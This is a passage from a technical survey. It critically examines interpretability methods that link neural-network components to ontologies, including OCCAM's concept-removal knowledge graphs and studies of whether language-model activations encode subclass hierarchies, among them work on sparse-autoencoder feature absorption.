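The gap between the first two rows comes from filters such as number 81. It is on the list for cats, but amplifying it to produce "cat" may push the network towards "dog", the filter's stronger class. Selecting filters from raw activations, without the records, also gave 58.9%, so the improvement came from the strongest-class rule. Chouman and colleagues argue that the rule is possible only because the records store a ranked list of concepts, but a plain table of each filter's selectivity for each class would also be enough to apply it.

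Multiplying an activation by 30 or more puts the network in a state that no photograph is likely to produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention have this problem, and gives multiplication by up to 15 as a likely example. The effect can be harmless, but an intervention can also produce the expected output through an unusual pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a demonstration in which changing activations worked through a normally dormant pathway, and a later paper that disputes how common this is.

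The random filters show that a large change alone is not enough to produce the target class, but not that the retrieved filters work the same way on an ordinary picture of a dog. When Chouman and colleagues multiplied activations by only 10, the success rate was 44%. They did not test a multiplier of 1.5, the default that the records store for users.

The zeroing test is more convincing because these filters often have an activation of zero on ordinary pictures. The loss also grew with the number of filters. The gap between retrieved and random filters was 11.2 points with three filters, 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight. Deer were an exception, with a gap of only 4.7 points.

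Few of the labelling studies described so far support their component labels with an intervention this direct. But the labels here are the network's own output classes. The tests show that certain filters help the network classify an image as "dog", but not whether those filters respond to fur, ears or grass in the background. The tests also would not show whether a label like "crosswalk" is correct, since it is not one of the scene classifier's outputs.

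### Attention heads in GPT-2

For GPT-2, Chouman and colleagues could compare their records with earlier findings. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified a set of attention heads that work together to find the indirect object of a sentence. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", these heads help the model continue with "Anna".

The results depended heavily on the choice of concepts. Chouman and colleagues first described each attention head with 48 linguistic concepts, such as nouns and punctuation, and these matched the known role of only 3 of 16 well-studied heads. They then switched to four concepts about where a head attends, such as the previous word or the position of the indirect object, and matched 13 of the 16. Attention heads move information between positions, so it makes sense to describe them by position. But the new concepts came from the research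 that had identified these kinds of head, so the 13 matches are not an independent test.

The researchers then searched the records for seven heads of the indirect-object circuit, using eight wordings of the question, and counted how many appeared in the first 30 results.

| What the search used | Share of the seven heads found |
|---|---|
| Concepts and relations | 41.1% |
| Concepts, relations and intervention settings | 37.5% |
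| Each whole record as a single text | 33.9% |
| All six fields | 19.6% |
| Randomly chosen heads | 30.4% |

Thirty heads chosen at random from 144 should contain about 21% of the seven on average, so the random draws in the table did rather better than expected. Even so, the search with all six fields did no better than chance. Chouman and colleagues found that the intervention settings were redundant and that the identity and statistics fields made the search worse. They call concepts and relations the "minimal-optimal" core of the record.

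That conclusion holds only for this kind of question. None of these searches named a head, so the identity field could only add noise, whereas it was essential for the two image models. The differences are also small, since the best combination found about 2.9 of the seven heads on average and searching each record as a single text found 2.4.

Interventions on the heads gave mixed results. Replacing the activations of retrieved heads with their averages changed several of GPT-2's behaviours two to four and a half times as much as replacing those of random heads. For the indirect-object task, the researchers inserted activations from one version of a sentence into a run on another and measured how much of the difference in the model's answer this transferred. Thirty retrieved heads transferred 40.9% of the difference, and thirty random ones 23.3%. With only seven heads, the retrieved ones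 transferred 3.7%, compared with about 5% for random heads and 11.7% for the seven known heads. Chouman and colleagues accept that their search finds heads with relevant descriptions, rather than the heads that matter most to the output.

### Lookup and deduction

In OWL terms, both systems contain assertions but no axioms, so they support lookup but not deduction. For example, the convolutional network's records mention dogs, cats and horses, but "animal" is not one of the ten classes. A semantic search for filters that respond to animals may find some of them, because "dog" and "animal" have similar meanings. Guaranteeing a complete answer would require an axiom such as Dog ⊑ Animal for each of the six animal classes.

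Axioms about the relations between components would help too. Each record lists only the ten components most strongly correlated with its own, so filter A's record may list filter B when B's record does not list A. An axiom that correlation is symmetric would supply the missing link. But adding an axiom that strong correlation is transitive would be a mistake. Two components are labelled "synergistic" in the records if their correlation is above 0.7, and when A and B have a correlation just above 0.7, as do B and C, the correlation between A and C can still be about zero. The feature graph would need a fixed set of relations before axioms could be added, because its links are labelled with free phrases, and a program would treat "is part of" and "belongs to" as different relations.

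The feature graph also has a tree that looks like a class hierarchy. Winnicki and colleagues use the tree to merge related features when the graph for a sentence is too crowded to read. A program builds the tree by grouping features with similar descriptions and writing a name meant to cover each group. The tree provides no subclass axioms, because similar descriptions are not evidence that everything in one class belongs to another.

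KB Bio 101, an earlier knowledge base, has a richer set of axioms for biology. The research institute SRI International built it by having biologists encode much of a college textbook. *Comparative analysis of knowledge representation and reasoning requirements* (Chaudhri, Elenius and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an axiom stating that every cell has a ribosome and a chromosome as parts. When asked how DNA relates to a gene, the system can answer that a DNA molecule has a DNA strand as a part, which in turn has a gene as a part. If the language model's features were linked to these classes, a user could ask for all features about parts of a cell, and a program could flag a link whose label makes the cell part of the ribosome.

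However, these conclusions would be about cells and would not automatically apply to the model. Every cell has a ribosome, but a sentence that mentions a cell need not mention a ribosome, so a ribosome feature can be inactive without contradiction. Subclass axioms apply better to the model, since a sentence about a eukaryotic cell is also about a cell. A later section covers whether language models' representations follow such axioms.

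Building such a knowledge base would take considerable work. KB Bio 101 has more than 5,500 classes and 100,000 axioms, and Chaudhri, Elenius and colleagues (2014) estimate in *KB Bio 101* that it took at least 12 person-years of work by biologists and 5 by knowledge engineers. It correctly answered more than 90% of over 2,000 test questions. Language models could probably draft such axioms much faster today, but finding the wrong ones would still require a similar test.

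OWL also cannot express everything in KB Bio 101. One axiom states that every eukaryotic cell has a nucleus and a chromosome, and that this chromosome is inside this nucleus. The links from the cell to each part and between the two parts form a loop. Description logics exclude most such loops so that reasoning always finishes, and the OWL version therefore loses some of the content. Chaudhri, Wessel and Heymans (2013), in *KB_Bio_101*, note that no known reasoner guarantees an answer for the full version.

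Much smaller sets of axioms can still be useful, as the animal example shows. But with a set of any size, someone has to connect each component to the right class, and the component's description may not be enough to do that. For example, the "yellow" feature appeared in sentences about Yellowstone.

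## Building an ontology of an image classifier from outside it

The graphs and records in the previous section come from a network's activations, which outsiders cannot read if a company offers its classifier only as an online service. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs only to submit images and read the returned scores, so it labels no neurons or features. Like the 2017 experiments on warehouses, it studies input-output behaviour, but it edits the images and builds a knowledge graph from the effects.

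### Removing one concept at a time

OCCAM processes each photograph in four steps:

1. Gemma 3, a multimodal language model from Google, lists concepts in the photograph, with no fixed vocabulary.
2. SAM3, a segmentation model that accepts text, marks the pixels of each concept. OCCAM drops any concept for which SAM3 finds no usable region.
3. LaMa, an inpainting model, fills the marked region with a plausible continuation of its surroundings. It removes one concept at a time, always starting from the original photograph.
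4. The classifier processes each edited photograph, and OCCAM records how far its confidence in the original answer has fallen.

If ŷ is the class that the classifier chose for photograph x, and x_k is the photograph without concept k, the score of k is

s(x, k) = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(x_k)

where f_ŷ is the classifier's confidence in ŷ. In one example, the concepts for a picture of a macaw, a large parrot, are "eye", "beak", "feathers" and "macaw". Suppose the classifier's confidence in "macaw" is 0.80 for the original, 0.78 without the beak and 0.04 without the whole bird. The beak then scores 0.02 and the macaw 0.76, which are drops of 2.5% and 95%.

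### The graph and a query

Russo and colleagues store the results as an RDF/OWL graph with four kinds of node: classes, images, concepts and pieces of evidence. Each piece of evidence describes one removal. It needs its own node because a triple such as "image 7, contains, beak" has no room for a score. With simplified names, the removal of the beak becomes:

- image 7, predicted as, Macaw
- evidence 1, concerns image, image 7
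- evidence 1, concerns concept, beak
- evidence 1, has score, 0.02

The evidence node also holds the mask and the edited picture, so a user can look at exactly what LaMa removed.

SPARQL is the standard language for querying RDF graphs. One of OCCAM's queries returns every concept that occurs in images of class 88, the macaws, along with the number of images with that concept, its average percentage drop and its average change in confidence. The count is useful because an average over two images is much less reliable than one over two hundred.

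A language model then writes a report from the results. According to the report on macaws, the average drops are extremely large for "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage", and very small for "beak" and "eye". The report suggests that the classifier does not mainly rely on the shape of the beak or eye, which people might consider typical of a macaw.

The language model produces this explanation by interpreting counts and averages from a query, which an ordinary database could also compute; no reasoner deduces it. Russo and colleagues run a reasoner, HermiT, mainly to check the graph for consistency, for example that evidence nodes link only to images and concepts. This check depends on the right axioms. If an evidence node links to a class where it should link to an image, HermiT may infer that the class is also an image, unless an axiom states that nothing is both.

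Russo and colleagues call the graph an ontology, but the graph they describe consists mostly of facts about individual removals. They impose no relations between concepts in advance and expect these to emerge from the averages.

### Whole birds and their parts

The macaw report compares a whole bird with its parts. Removing "parrot" also removes the beak and the eye, and the edited picture no longer shows a macaw. Any accurate classifier should lose confidence, whichever features it relied on. "Parrot", "avian", "tropical bird" and "macaw" probably also make SAM3 select nearly the same pixels, in which case their large drops in confidence are one result repeated four times. Subclass axioms (Macaw ⊑ Parrot ⊑ Bird) would let a program group these names. An axiom that every bird has a beak as a part would let it warn users against treating "bird" and "beak" as competing explanations.

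The low score for "beak" is also ambiguous. Suppose a classifier outputs "macaw" whenever it detects either a hooked beak or bright plumage. If an image shows both, removing only one leaves the output unchanged, so both score close to zero even though the classifier uses both.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) address this problem by searching for sets of concepts. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction, here the beak and plumage together. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that keeps the prediction the same when all other concepts are removed, here either the beak or the plumage. An abductive explanation resembles a justification in an ontology, with the classifier in place of the reasoner. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough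 for the correct answer. OCCAM cannot erase concepts from a network's activations, as Canizales and colleagues do, but it could remove pairs of concepts from the picture.

### The size of the removed region

A mask for a whole bird covers much more of the picture than a mask for its eye, and replacing a large region may lower confidence whatever that region contains. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) calculated from ImageNet's bounding boxes that the main object takes up about half of the image on average. Removing "macaw" could therefore require LaMa to generate a large part of the picture.

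OCCAM stores the area of each mask in the graph as a percentage of the image. However, the article gives no mask areas for the macaws or for either of its benchmarks, so it does not show that the drops exceed what size alone would cause. In the main test, Russo and colleagues exclude only masks that cover 99% or more of the image. A query could easily return each concept's average area next to its average drop. Removing a random region of the same size from the same picture would be a stronger check.

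Size also complicates the comparison with CE-FAM, an earlier method that locates concepts using a network's activations. Russo and colleagues removed the regions found by each method from 15,380 images in Broden, the collection behind Network Dissection:

| Network | Average drop, CE-FAM | Average drop, OCCAM | Largest drop per image, CE-FAM | Largest drop per image, OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
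| ResNet50 | 44.2% | 47.2% | 84.1% | 93.9% |
| ResNet18 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 87.8% | 95.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 87.0% | 96.2% |

OCCAM also found usable concepts in 99.6% of images, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM. But the average drops differ by only about three points, and slightly larger masks could explain that. The largest drops are close to 100%, probably because Gemma's list usually includes the main object.

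Russo and colleagues adjusted the scores for size only in their test of five models that classify images by matching them to text. When they removed one, two and three of each model's most influential concepts from the images, accuracy fell from 69% to 23%, 11% and 7% for one version of CLIP, and from 78% to 29%, 17% and 14% for SigLIP. They suggest that SigLIP may rely on more of the image. That is possible, but they removed different regions for each model and did not compare the results with removing random regions.

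For pictures of volleyball, the influential concepts included hair for all the models and smiling faces for two. These results are more informative than the macaw scores, because a picture without hair can still show a volleyball. Working independently with a different classifier, Fatima and colleagues found that volleyball was one of the classes most often recognised when the object was no longer in the picture. Both results suggest that classifiers rely on what surrounds the ball.

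### The accuracy of the masks

Russo and colleagues also tested whether OCCAM's regions match the masks in ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with the objects outlined. The table shows the hit rate, the share of regions that matched well enough to pass a fixed threshold:

| Method | ResNet50 | ResNet18 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| WWW (also based on CLIP) | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
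| CE-FAM | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| OCCAM | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

CE-FAM does better on two of the three networks. OCCAM's results barely change across networks, since SAM3 draws the regions without using information about the classifier. The classifier affects the results only through a heatmap that Russo and colleagues added for this test. For each image, they also chose the concept whose name was closest to the correct label. The test therefore mostly measures how well SAM3 outlines an object when given its name.

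SAM3 can also outline an object when given the wrong name. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested segmentation models on 2,146 edited pictures, each with a correct and a misleading name. SAM3 confidently marked a teddy bear in the snow when the prompt was "polar bear". If Gemma proposes a concept that is not in the picture, SAM3 may still mark something, and the graph will hold a score under the wrong name.

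### Traces of the edit

A classifier may also react to the filling. Russo and colleagues checked for this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of two image collections and is 0 when those statistics match. The distance between the original and edited images was 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on ImageNet-S, which they consider negligible. But a measure of whole collections can miss traces in individual images, and the distances may be low partly because many of the edits were small.

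Other studies give reasons for caution. According to *OSOR* (2026), a paper on object removal, an object's shadows and reflections are difficult to remove along with it. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes tests on a harbour seal detector. In some cases, one replacement for a seal eliminated the detection, while a similar-looking one left it with a confidence of 0.45. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), filling regions with the average colour instead of blurring them changed the ranking of the explanation methods being compared. Repeating each of OCCAM's removals with several fillings would show how much the scores depend on LaMa.

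Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, avoid much of the problem by using composite pictures, such as birds on land or water backgrounds, in which they can replace one part without changing the rest. They first measure the same kind of drop as OCCAM. Then they run the network on the original picture and copy in activations from the edited one, only at the positions of the replaced part. This reproduces most of the drop in early layers but not in later ones, because by then the part's influence has spread to other positions. OCCAM's score gives the total effect of a removal but cannot show where in the network it arises.

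### How readers rated the reports

To test whether the graph improves the written reports, Russo and colleagues gave a language model the same results as plain text, as JSON (a common data format) and as a graph it could query. Four other language models and 30 people then rated the reports, which covered five classes, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models' ratings averaged 4.78 for the graph versions, 4.31 for plain text and 4.23 for JSON. The people's ratings were closer together, at 4.70, 4.55 and 4.33 in the same order.

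With five classes, one extra point for one report raises a language model's average score by 0.2, which is the whole difference between graph and plain text for two of the four models. The raters also judged how well the reports matched a set of images rather than how well they described the classifier, so a report that wrongly dismissed the beak could still score highly if its other statements matched the images.

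### Models that write their own axioms

A multimodal model can classify an image and explain its answer in the same response, so one could ask it to write the axioms itself. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, tried this with four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout. Each model saw one or five labelled examples of two to four classes, then classified a new image. The images showed flowers, pets, textures or everyday objects. The study compared five conditions over 2,080 runs. A version of GPT-5 scored the explanations from 1 to 5.

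| What the model had to write | Average accuracy | Accuracy of Qwen3 VL 8B | Logical coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the class | 93.8% | 95.1% | not applicable |
| A short explanation in ordinary language | 93.6% | 92.7% | 4.84 |
| A list of visible features | 93.1% | 93.8% | 4.89 |
| Features and if-then rules | 92.3% | 92.4% | 4.72 |
| Description logic axioms and assertions | 90.1% | 83.0% | 2.97 |

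Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone. Average accuracy falls at each step, but most of the decline comes from Qwen. Without Qwen, the average falls only from 93.3% to 92.5% between the first and last conditions, and LLaMA was slightly more accurate with axioms than without. These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may handle the format better.

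The evidence that the axioms were poor is clearer. They scored much lower than the other explanations for coherence, following instructions and mentioning what was in the image. Their coherence was also almost uncorrelated with whether the answer was correct (0.04, compared with 0.36 for explanations in ordinary language).

The prompt may have contributed to this. It required axioms in the form Class1 ⊑ hasVisualFeature(F1), which lacks the ∃ that description logic requires. It also defined this form to mean that images of the class "tend to" have the feature, whereas ⊑ allows no exceptions. A reasoner would have rejected the notation, but the study used a language model to score the axioms and checked a sample of the scores against human ratings.

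Even a correct axiom may not support the model's answer. From Tulip ⊑ ∃has.CupShape, a reasoner cannot infer that a cup-shaped flower is a tulip. For that, it needs an axiom in the other direction or a full definition:

Tulip ≡ ∃has.CupShape ⊓ ∃has.SixPetals

If the model's output also describes the flower in the picture as cup-shaped with six petals, the reasoner can prove that the flower is a tulip. The proof would still be valid if the petal count were wrong, and Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues found that a model could name a flower correctly while miscounting its petals. Two labelled pictures of tulips also aren't enough to establish a definition of all tulips.

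As with the drawn trains, the proof doesn't show that the model used the features the proof mentions. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning can differ from its internal computation. Asking for axioms can also change the answer, as Qwen's results show, so the axioms may not explain how the model classifies images when it gives only a label. One could test the axioms with OCCAM's approach, by editing the picture so that the flower has five petals and checking whether the model still answers "tulip".

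## Whether language models' representations follow the subclass relation

Suppose a researcher labels one feature of a language model "eagle" and another "bird", and an ontology contains the axiom Eagle ⊑ Bird. If the eagle feature is active on a sentence, a reasoner can infer that the sentence is about a bird. This inference is correct about the sentence, but it doesn't show that the bird feature was active, or that the model used any representation of birds. Drawing such conclusions about the model requires evidence that its representations follow the same axioms as the labels.

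### Concepts as overlapping regions

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes how a model's activations could encode subclass relations. Each attribute, such as "has feathers", has a direction d and a threshold τ, and a concept with activations v has the attribute if v · d ≥ τ. The points that meet this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes corresponds to the region where their half-spaces overlap.

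Subsumption is represented as the containment of one region in another. Suppose birds are the things that have feathers and lay eggs, and eagles are the things that have feathers, lay eggs and hunt. The eagle region then lies inside the bird region, because anything that meets the three conditions for eagles also meets the two for birds.

Xiong combines two concepts with "and" by keeping all the attributes of both, which gives the overlap of their regions. Xiong combines them with "or" by taking the smallest concept that covers both. This is broader than ⊔ in description logic, where Eagle ⊔ Sparrow contains only eagles and sparrows. A concept defined by the attributes they share also contains penguins.

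In a lattice, any two concepts have a most general common subconcept (their meet) and a most specific common superconcept (their join). Xiong proves that attributes with thresholds always produce a lattice, but the proof applies to any table of objects and attributes, so random directions would produce one too. Tests therefore need to check whether the model's lattice matches the subclass relations that people accept.

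### The inclusion score

Real concepts rarely fall neatly on one side of a boundary, so Xiong measures containment by degree:

Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)), where φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ)

The sums run over all attributes m. The value π_A(m) measures how far concept A lies along the direction for m, after a shift that puts the threshold at zero. Xiong scales each concept's vector of values to length 1. The function σ maps A's value to a number between 0 and 1, and φ gives more weight to the attributes that are strongest in B. The score is high if A has the attributes that are typical of B.

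Here are two made-up concepts with two attributes:

| | Has feathers | Hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Bird | 0.8 | −0.6 |

To test whether eagles are birds, we take the weights from the bird row, φ(0.8) = 1.17 and φ(−0.6) = 0.44. The eagle row gives σ(0.6) = 0.65 and σ(0.8) = 0.69. The score is (1.17 × 0.65 + 0.44 × 0.69) / (1.17 + 0.44) = 0.66. The score for birds being eagles is 0.51. The correct direction scores higher because eagles have the feathers typical of birds, but hunting, which is typical of eagles, is not typical of birds in general.

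The score doesn't behave like a subclass relation in other respects, though. Every class is a subclass of itself, but the score for birds being birds is only 0.60, lower than the score for eagles being birds. The subclass relation is also transitive, so a reasoner can infer that eagles are animals because eagles are birds and birds are animals. With a fixed cut-off on the score, A can count as included in B, and B in C, without A counting as included in C. With 100 attributes of similar strength, scaling to length 1 leaves each value near 0.1 or −0.1, so all scores fall between about 0.475 and 0.525.

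### Results on five WordNet domains

Xiong tested the hypothesis on concepts from five parts of WordNet. WordNet has subclass links but no attributes, so GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, proposed attributes such as "can fly" and decided which concepts have them. Xiong used these labels both to find the attribute directions and as the correct answers for the attribute test. The subclass test used WordNet's own links. These are the F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta:

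| Domain | Concepts | Attributes | Recovering attributes | Recovering subclass links | Subclass links, baseline using averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4% | 70.4% | 63.8% |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1% | 75.4% | 55.7% |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 59.1% |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0% | 69.6% | 56.8% |

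Random directions scored between 33% and 50% on subclass links, so the activations contain information about the hierarchy. Results were similar for Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, except that the baseline did better than Xiong's method for plants in Mistral (60.5% compared with 57.1%). Larger Llama models did better, especially on events and cognition.

An F1 of 77% is still far too low for deduction. A reasoner applies an axiom without exception, so one wrong link near the top of a hierarchy would affect every class below it.

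The attribute scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, which probably learned from much of the same text as the models under test. The directions used to recover the subclass links also depend on GPT-4o, although the links themselves do not. Xiong doesn't check how well GPT-4o's table of attributes alone predicts the links. If the table did about as well, the 77% would be weak evidence about Llama's geometry. The activations come from concept names without context, so the test doesn't show what happens when the model processes a sentence about an eagle.

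The evidence for "and" and "or" is weaker. For "horse" and "zebra", the top results for "and" included pony, stallion and mare, none of which is a zebra. The formulas may be partly responsible. The published formula for "and" takes the smaller of the two concepts' values for each attribute, but a concept that combines all the attributes of both should take the larger.

### Linear maps from child to parent

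In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchy in a model's middle layers and tested whether it affects the output. For the prompt "Tokyo is part of", they used a linear map, Ws + b, where s is the activations at "Tokyo", to approximate the model's computation from "Tokyo" in an earlier layer to "Japan" in a later one. They fitted a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy, then ran each map backwards to get a direction for each parent in the space of its children's activations.

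They measured accuracy, which is how often the parent with the best-matching direction is the right one, and causality, which is how often an intervention works. For example, they subtracted the direction for France from the activations at "Paris", added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy, tested them on others, and used only examples that the model already answered correctly.

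| Directions used, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Linear maps | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Average activations of each parent's children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Random directions of the same size | not applicable | 0.0014 |

The comparison with random directions shows that the size of the change alone can't explain the effect. As a second control, Sakata and colleagues shuffled the correct parents within each level to check whether the maps only distinguish general concepts from specific ones. Accuracy fell below 0.02 in all four models they tested.

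A causality of 0.56 can make the intervention look more powerful than it is, because the measure only requires the new parent to overtake the old one. The new parent became the top answer in 31.1% of cases. Results also vary widely by model. On organisms, Llama 3.1 8B reached an accuracy of 0.75 and a causality of 0.53, while the larger Qwen3 14B reached 0.80 and 0.12. One can read the parent from Qwen's activations, but changing them along the same direction rarely changes the answer.

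Not all of these hierarchies consist of subclass relations. Tokyo is part of Japan, and Lionel Messi is a member of the class of soccer players, but neither is a subclass. The organisms are the closest match to the eagle example, but they also include a clear failure. For "dolphin", the best-matching direction was correctly "cetacean" at one level but "fish" at the next. An ontology in which all cetaceans are mammals and no mammal is a fish would rule out this pair of readings.

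Sakata and colleagues also tested whether changing a concept's parent changes its more distant ancestors. They edited the activations for a city to move it to another country, then asked the model separately for its country, region and continent. When only the country should have changed, the region and the continent each stayed the same in 85% of cases. When all three should have changed, the new country overtook the old one in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%.

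If these figures cover the same cities, the model's answer changed to the new continent but not to the new country for at least a third of them. The model would rank Europe above Asia for a city that it still places in Japan. So although an edit at one level affects the others, the levels don't depend on one another as they would in an ontology. The researchers say their results do not establish that an edit rewrites a complete tree.

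The maps are also specific to each domain. Using a single map for all five domains lowered causality from 0.56 to 0.36, and interventions with a map from one domain often failed in another. Llama seems to have no single direction or map for the subclass relation, whereas in an ontology ⊑ means the same thing between any two classes.

### Which word is the more general

A model could encode that "eagle" and "bird" are related without encoding which is the broader class. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) tested for this by reversing word pairs. They trained probes on prompts such as "The word A relates to B" to recognise several relations from WordNet, including hypernymy and hyponymy, the two directions of the subclass relation between words. They then swapped the words in each test pair. Swapping should turn hypernymy into hyponymy and vice versa,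 and leave unrelated pairs unrelated. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap:

| Original label of the pair | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.81 |
| Hyponymy | 0.67 → 0.43 | 0.74 → 0.45 | 0.89 → 0.65 |
| Unrelated | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

The probes detect the direction of the subclass relation. A probe that ignored word order would give a pair the same label after its terms were swapped, so with an accuracy of 0.88 on the original pairs, it could label only about 12% of the swapped pairs correctly. Llama's probe labelled 81% and 65% of them correctly.

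Diera and Scherp conclude from the larger drops in the second row that models favour hypernymy over hyponymy. This is hard to accept, because after the swap the correct label for those pairs *is* hypernymy, so the low scores are failures to detect the relation that the models supposedly favour. The two sets contain different pairs, so another possible explanation is that the probe partly learned which words are typical of each set.

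They also found that inserting and removing sparse autoencoder features changed the probe's answers in Llama. But they measured the effect only on the probe and make no claim about the model's output.

### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

A hierarchical arrangement of concepts might suggest that a model has learned something like subclass axioms. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) offer a simpler explanation. They found that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy also tend to appear near each other in text. The strength of this association falls off roughly exponentially with the number of links d between two words:

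f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d)

"Bird" and "animal" are one link apart and have an association of 0.57. "Bird" and "fish" are two links apart (0.17), and "bird" and "flower" are four links apart (0.01). Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, effectively learns vectors whose dot products match these associations.

Nava and Wyart prove that such vectors are arranged by hierarchy. Apart from a general direction that doesn't separate the branches, the words vary most along the direction that separates the broadest branches, such as animals from plants, and next most along directions that separate finer ones, such as birds from fish and flowers from trees. They assume only that the tree branches evenly and that the association between words is positive and falls with their distance in the tree.

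The researchers tested the prediction on many 15-word trees from WordNet. They compared the predicted directions with those in word2vec and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words. Both matched the prediction much better than they did when the researchers shuffled the words.

They also reproduced a pattern that earlier researchers had reported in Gemma, in which the difference between a child's vector and its parent's is roughly perpendicular to the parent's. Vectors calculated from the formula for f alone show the same pattern, so it is not enough to show that the representation of "eagle" contains "bird" plus an independent refinement, which is roughly what the axiom Eagle ⊑ Bird would suggest.

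A hierarchical layout is therefore weak evidence that a model follows subclass axioms. The co-occurrence of "eagle" and "bird" is also symmetric, whereas Eagle ⊑ Bird holds in only one direction. This is compatible with the interventions by Sakata and colleagues, because a model may well use a layout it learned from word statistics. The theory covers only fixed vectors for unambiguous words, and Nava and Wyart leave open how far it extends to activations in context.

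### Feature absorption

Sparse autoencoders add another difficulty, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They found that a feature for a general concept often stays inactive when a feature for a more specific concept is active. This results from the way these autoencoders learn.

Suppose that b is the direction for "bird", and e is a perpendicular direction for whatever distinguishes eagles from other birds, both of length 1. A sentence about an eagle produces the activations b + e. The autoencoder can rebuild them in two ways:

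- With a feature for b and a feature for e, each with an activation of 1. The sparsity penalty λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …) is then 2λ.
- With a single feature for the combined direction (b + e)/√2, with an activation of √2. The penalty is then 1.41λ.

Both reconstructions are perfect, but using a single feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. Training therefore favours an eagle feature that includes the bird direction, and a bird feature that stays inactive for eagles. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. When one of four concepts appeared only when another did, the autoencoder learned a feature for the general concept that was inactive whenever the specific one was present. When all four concepts were independent, it learned each of them correctly.

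Their main example in a real model concerns spelling. One autoencoder feature for Gemma 2 2B was active on most words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but not on "short", which had its own feature. Setting the "short" feature to zero made the model much less able to give the word's first letter. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the feature's component along the "starts with S" direction. The model therefore still represented the general concept and used it, but the autoencoder had included it in the "short" feature.

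Absorption breaks the subclass axiom at the level of features. The feature labelled "bird" detects Bird ⊓ ¬Eagle, or birds that are not eagles. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the same idea in terms of sets, in which the child concept is a subset of the parent concept but some inputs in the child concept do not activate the parent's feature.

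If an inactive "bird" feature counts as "not a bird", a sentence about an eagle yields Eagle(x) and ¬Bird(x), which contradict the axiom that every eagle is a bird. If it counts as unknown, the reasoner correctly infers that the sentence is about a bird, but anyone who looks for the "bird" feature will find it inactive. Switching off the "bird" feature can also mislead, because it leaves the bird direction in place for eagles. If one adds every ancestor to the annotations, as the Gene Ontology's rule requires, the absorbed cases count as misses for the general feature even where its label is otherwise right.

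Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place. Most of this evidence concerns first letters, which are easy to check. One could measure how common absorption is among ordinary classes by counting how often a feature labelled with a WordNet class is active while the feature for its superclass is not.

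Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, do study WordNet classes, but they use "absorption" for nearly the opposite problem, in which specific concepts disappear into a general one. If k related concepts are present at once, such as apple, banana and pear, the autoencoder can use k specific features or one feature for fruit. With a penalty of λ per active feature, the specific features cost λk and rebuild the activations exactly. The fruit feature costs λ plus an error of α²k, where α measures how much each fruit differs from the general direction. The single feature is cheaper when

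λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With three fruits and α² = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. In two layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the dictionary's directions followed the predicted order across families of related words set aside for testing (correlations of −0.605 and −0.914). Zhang and colleagues adopted this measure only after their preregistered measure proved to depend mainly on family size. Losing the eagle feature doesn't violate Eagle ⊑ Bird, since the bird feature is still active, but it leaves no feature to label "eagle".

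### Autoencoders designed for hierarchy

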